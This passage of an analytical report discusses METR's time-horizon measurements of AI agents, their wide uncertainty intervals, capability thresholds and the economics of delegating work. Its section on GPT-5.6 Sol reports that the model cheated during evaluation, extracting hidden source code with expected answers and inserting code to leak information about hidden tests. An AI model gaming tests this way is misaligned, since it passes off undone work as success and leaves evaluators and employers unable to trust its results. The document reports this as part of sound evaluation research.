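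The same problem could soon arise at a work-week, or 40 hours. METR's November update added tasks with much longer estimated times, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. The older tasks stop at about 30 hours. If success rates drop between 30 and 50 hours, the change from old tasks to new ones may be the reason. METR would need tasks of the same kind on both sides of 40 hours to check this.

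### No tasks as long as a work-week

The task suite that METR used for most of 2026 can't show what happens to success rates at a work-week or beyond. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the suite has 228 tasks, that 31 of them take eight hours or more, and that METR timed people on only five of those 31. None takes more than 30 hours, so when METR gives a horizon of 40 hours, it is extrapolating from shorter tasks.

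Errors in the estimated task lengths would blur a sharp drop in success even if there were enough tasks. METR calculated in its March analysis that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160, or from just over a work-day to almost a work-month. If success fell sharply at 40 hours of real work, a graph against estimated hours would show a gentle slope. The smoothness of METR's data is therefore good evidence against a large drop at a few hours, but very weak evidence about one at 40 or 167 hours.

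Adding long tasks makes the measurements more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. But the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied on five chosen tasks, including a restricted version of a contest in training a language model quickly. METR assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and did not try to check whether it had reached any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

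### Placing a model on a level

METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it measured in spring 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, or from just over a work-day to well over a work-week. A developer that has promised safeguards at 40 hours should probably act on the upper end, because acting late could be dangerous, but one that wants to advertise a work-week model should have to use the lower end. The two ends are 2.7 doublings apart, or eight months at a doubling time of 89 days.

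*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that such intervals are too wide to separate even GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an obviously better model that came out 15 months later. This criticism is only partly fair because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, the errors are highly correlated between models. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, it would overestimate every model's horizon. It can therefore rank two models, or measure a doubling time, much more accurately than it can measure any one model's horizon. But this doesn't help to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number of hours. If the tasks were unusually easy, every model would appear to cross it too early.

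It isn't even certain that Claude Opus 4.6 had an eight-hour horizon. METR's March analysis shows how reasonable changes would move the official figure.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |

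Oddly, the first change improves the model's results but shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by being flatter, so it falls to 50% at a longer task duration. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, and it reaches 50% at a shorter duration.

The last row depends on four public machine-learning tasks, all of which METR counts as eight hours long. Opus 4.6 did much better on them than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR also considers the correction for task lengths very uncertain. All of these values lie within METR's published margin of error, but two of the three changes put the model below a work-day.

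Using an 80% success rate doesn't solve the problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis of METR's data, separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a task picked at random, which may be unusually hard. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, the first meaning gives 110 minutes and the second gives 5 minutes, while METR's own figure is 42 minutes.

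METR staff agreed that the random-task meaning is the right one and replied that their method is closer to it. They doubted that the value could be as low as five minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suggested that the re-analysis overstates how much tasks vary in difficulty, because it treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences. That explanation is plausible, but experts using the same data still get 80% horizons that differ by far more than the gap between a work-day and a work-week.

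### Three levels for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

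| How cheating counts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Work-day |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Work-week |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Work-month |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer because the work wasn't done. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure could understate what it can do. Counting cheating as success is surely too generous. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the top of the resulting interval is nearly six work-years.

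METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. If so, an evaluator could move a model from one level to another by rewriting the prompt.

METR didn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research, and concluded that Sol could not, partly because of other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly because the long-term trend made a sudden leap unlikely. An evaluator bound by a rule with a 167-hour threshold could not have determined whether the rule applied.

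### How far apart the thresholds are

Moving from one threshold to the next takes two to four doublings. The table converts these into months using two doubling times, METR's January 2026 estimate of 89 days for models since 2024 and a round figure of four months.

| Step | Doublings | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 40 hours | 2.3 | 7 months | 9 months |
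| 40 to 167 hours | 2.1 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 167 to 2,000 hours | 3.6 | 10 months | 14 months |

METR's intervals often run from half the central estimate to twice it, a fourfold range that is about as wide as the gap between a work-week and a work-month. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that a model has passed one of these thresholds only when its central estimate is about twice the threshold, which is halfway to the next in doublings. By then, three or four months may have passed.

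An agent's success rate also takes longer to rise from 20% to 80% at one threshold than its horizon takes to grow from that threshold to the next. On the logistic curve, that rise requires the horizon to grow 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, which takes nearly 14 months at 89 days per doubling. An agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of work-day tasks, 50% of work-week tasks and 23% of work-month tasks, so calling it a work-week agent leaves out success rates that an employer would want to know.

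### Can usefulness jump where success does not?

A smooth rise in success can still produce a sudden change in what people do, because an employer either hands over a job or doesn't. Suppose a job would take a person t hours, checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and the check catches every failure. If the attempt fails, the person does the job from scratch. Ignoring the cost of running the agent, it is worth trying if

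p > c / t

When checking takes half as long as doing the work, the agent has to succeed more than half the time, so the longest job worth giving it equals its 50% horizon. When checking takes a tenth as long, a 10% success rate is enough. On the logistic curve, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would then be worth trying on jobs of up to about 100 hours. If checking takes four-fifths as long, that agent's limit falls to 1.6 hours.

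Making checks easier can therefore change an agent's usefulness faster than improving the model does. Cutting the effort of a check from half of the work to a tenth extends the longest worthwhile job as much as 3.7 doublings of the horizon, which would take about 11 months at 89 days each. The gain is smaller on the declining-hazard curve, where the limit is 59 hours instead of 100. A good set of automatic tests could suddenly bring such a change at any task length.

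The calculation is different when nobody can check the work. If an undetected failure does harm worth L hours of the person's time, handing over the job pays only if

p > 1 − t / L

If the harm is 50 times the labour saved, the agent has to succeed 98% of the time. Thomas Kwa writes in METR's January note that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because failures are costly and hard to spot. The next table shows the 50% horizon an agent would need to succeed at 98% of eight-hour tasks.

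| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Time to get there from 8 hours, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 270 hours | 15 months |
| Logistic | 730 hours | 19 months |
| Declining hazard | 2,900 hours | 25 months |

On every curve, the agent passes the work-month threshold before anyone could leave it alone with a day's work of this kind. On the declining-hazard curve, it also passes a work-year before then. These figures are rough because the curves differ most at very high success rates, where there is least data. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. Agents also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. If an agent fails 3% of its attempts for reasons unrelated to task length, it cannot reach a 98% success rate, however long its horizon.

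Much of an agent's work falls between these two cases, with someone stepping in when it goes wrong. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation here. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways. Suppose a researcher used to step in eight times during a project, for 15 minutes each. If the better agent needs help four times and each problem takes 30 minutes to sort out, the researcher still spends two hours helping it. Kwa says that measuring the real gain would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

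An individual employer may well see a jump in its use of agents. A company with hundreds of jobs that are about equally long and easy to check could go from giving agents none of them to giving them all within a few months. But another company's jobs will differ in length and in the cost of checking, so it will switch at a different horizon. Across many employers, use would rise gradually unless a large share of them had the same break-even point. Nobody has shown that there is such a common point at eight, 40 or 167 hours.
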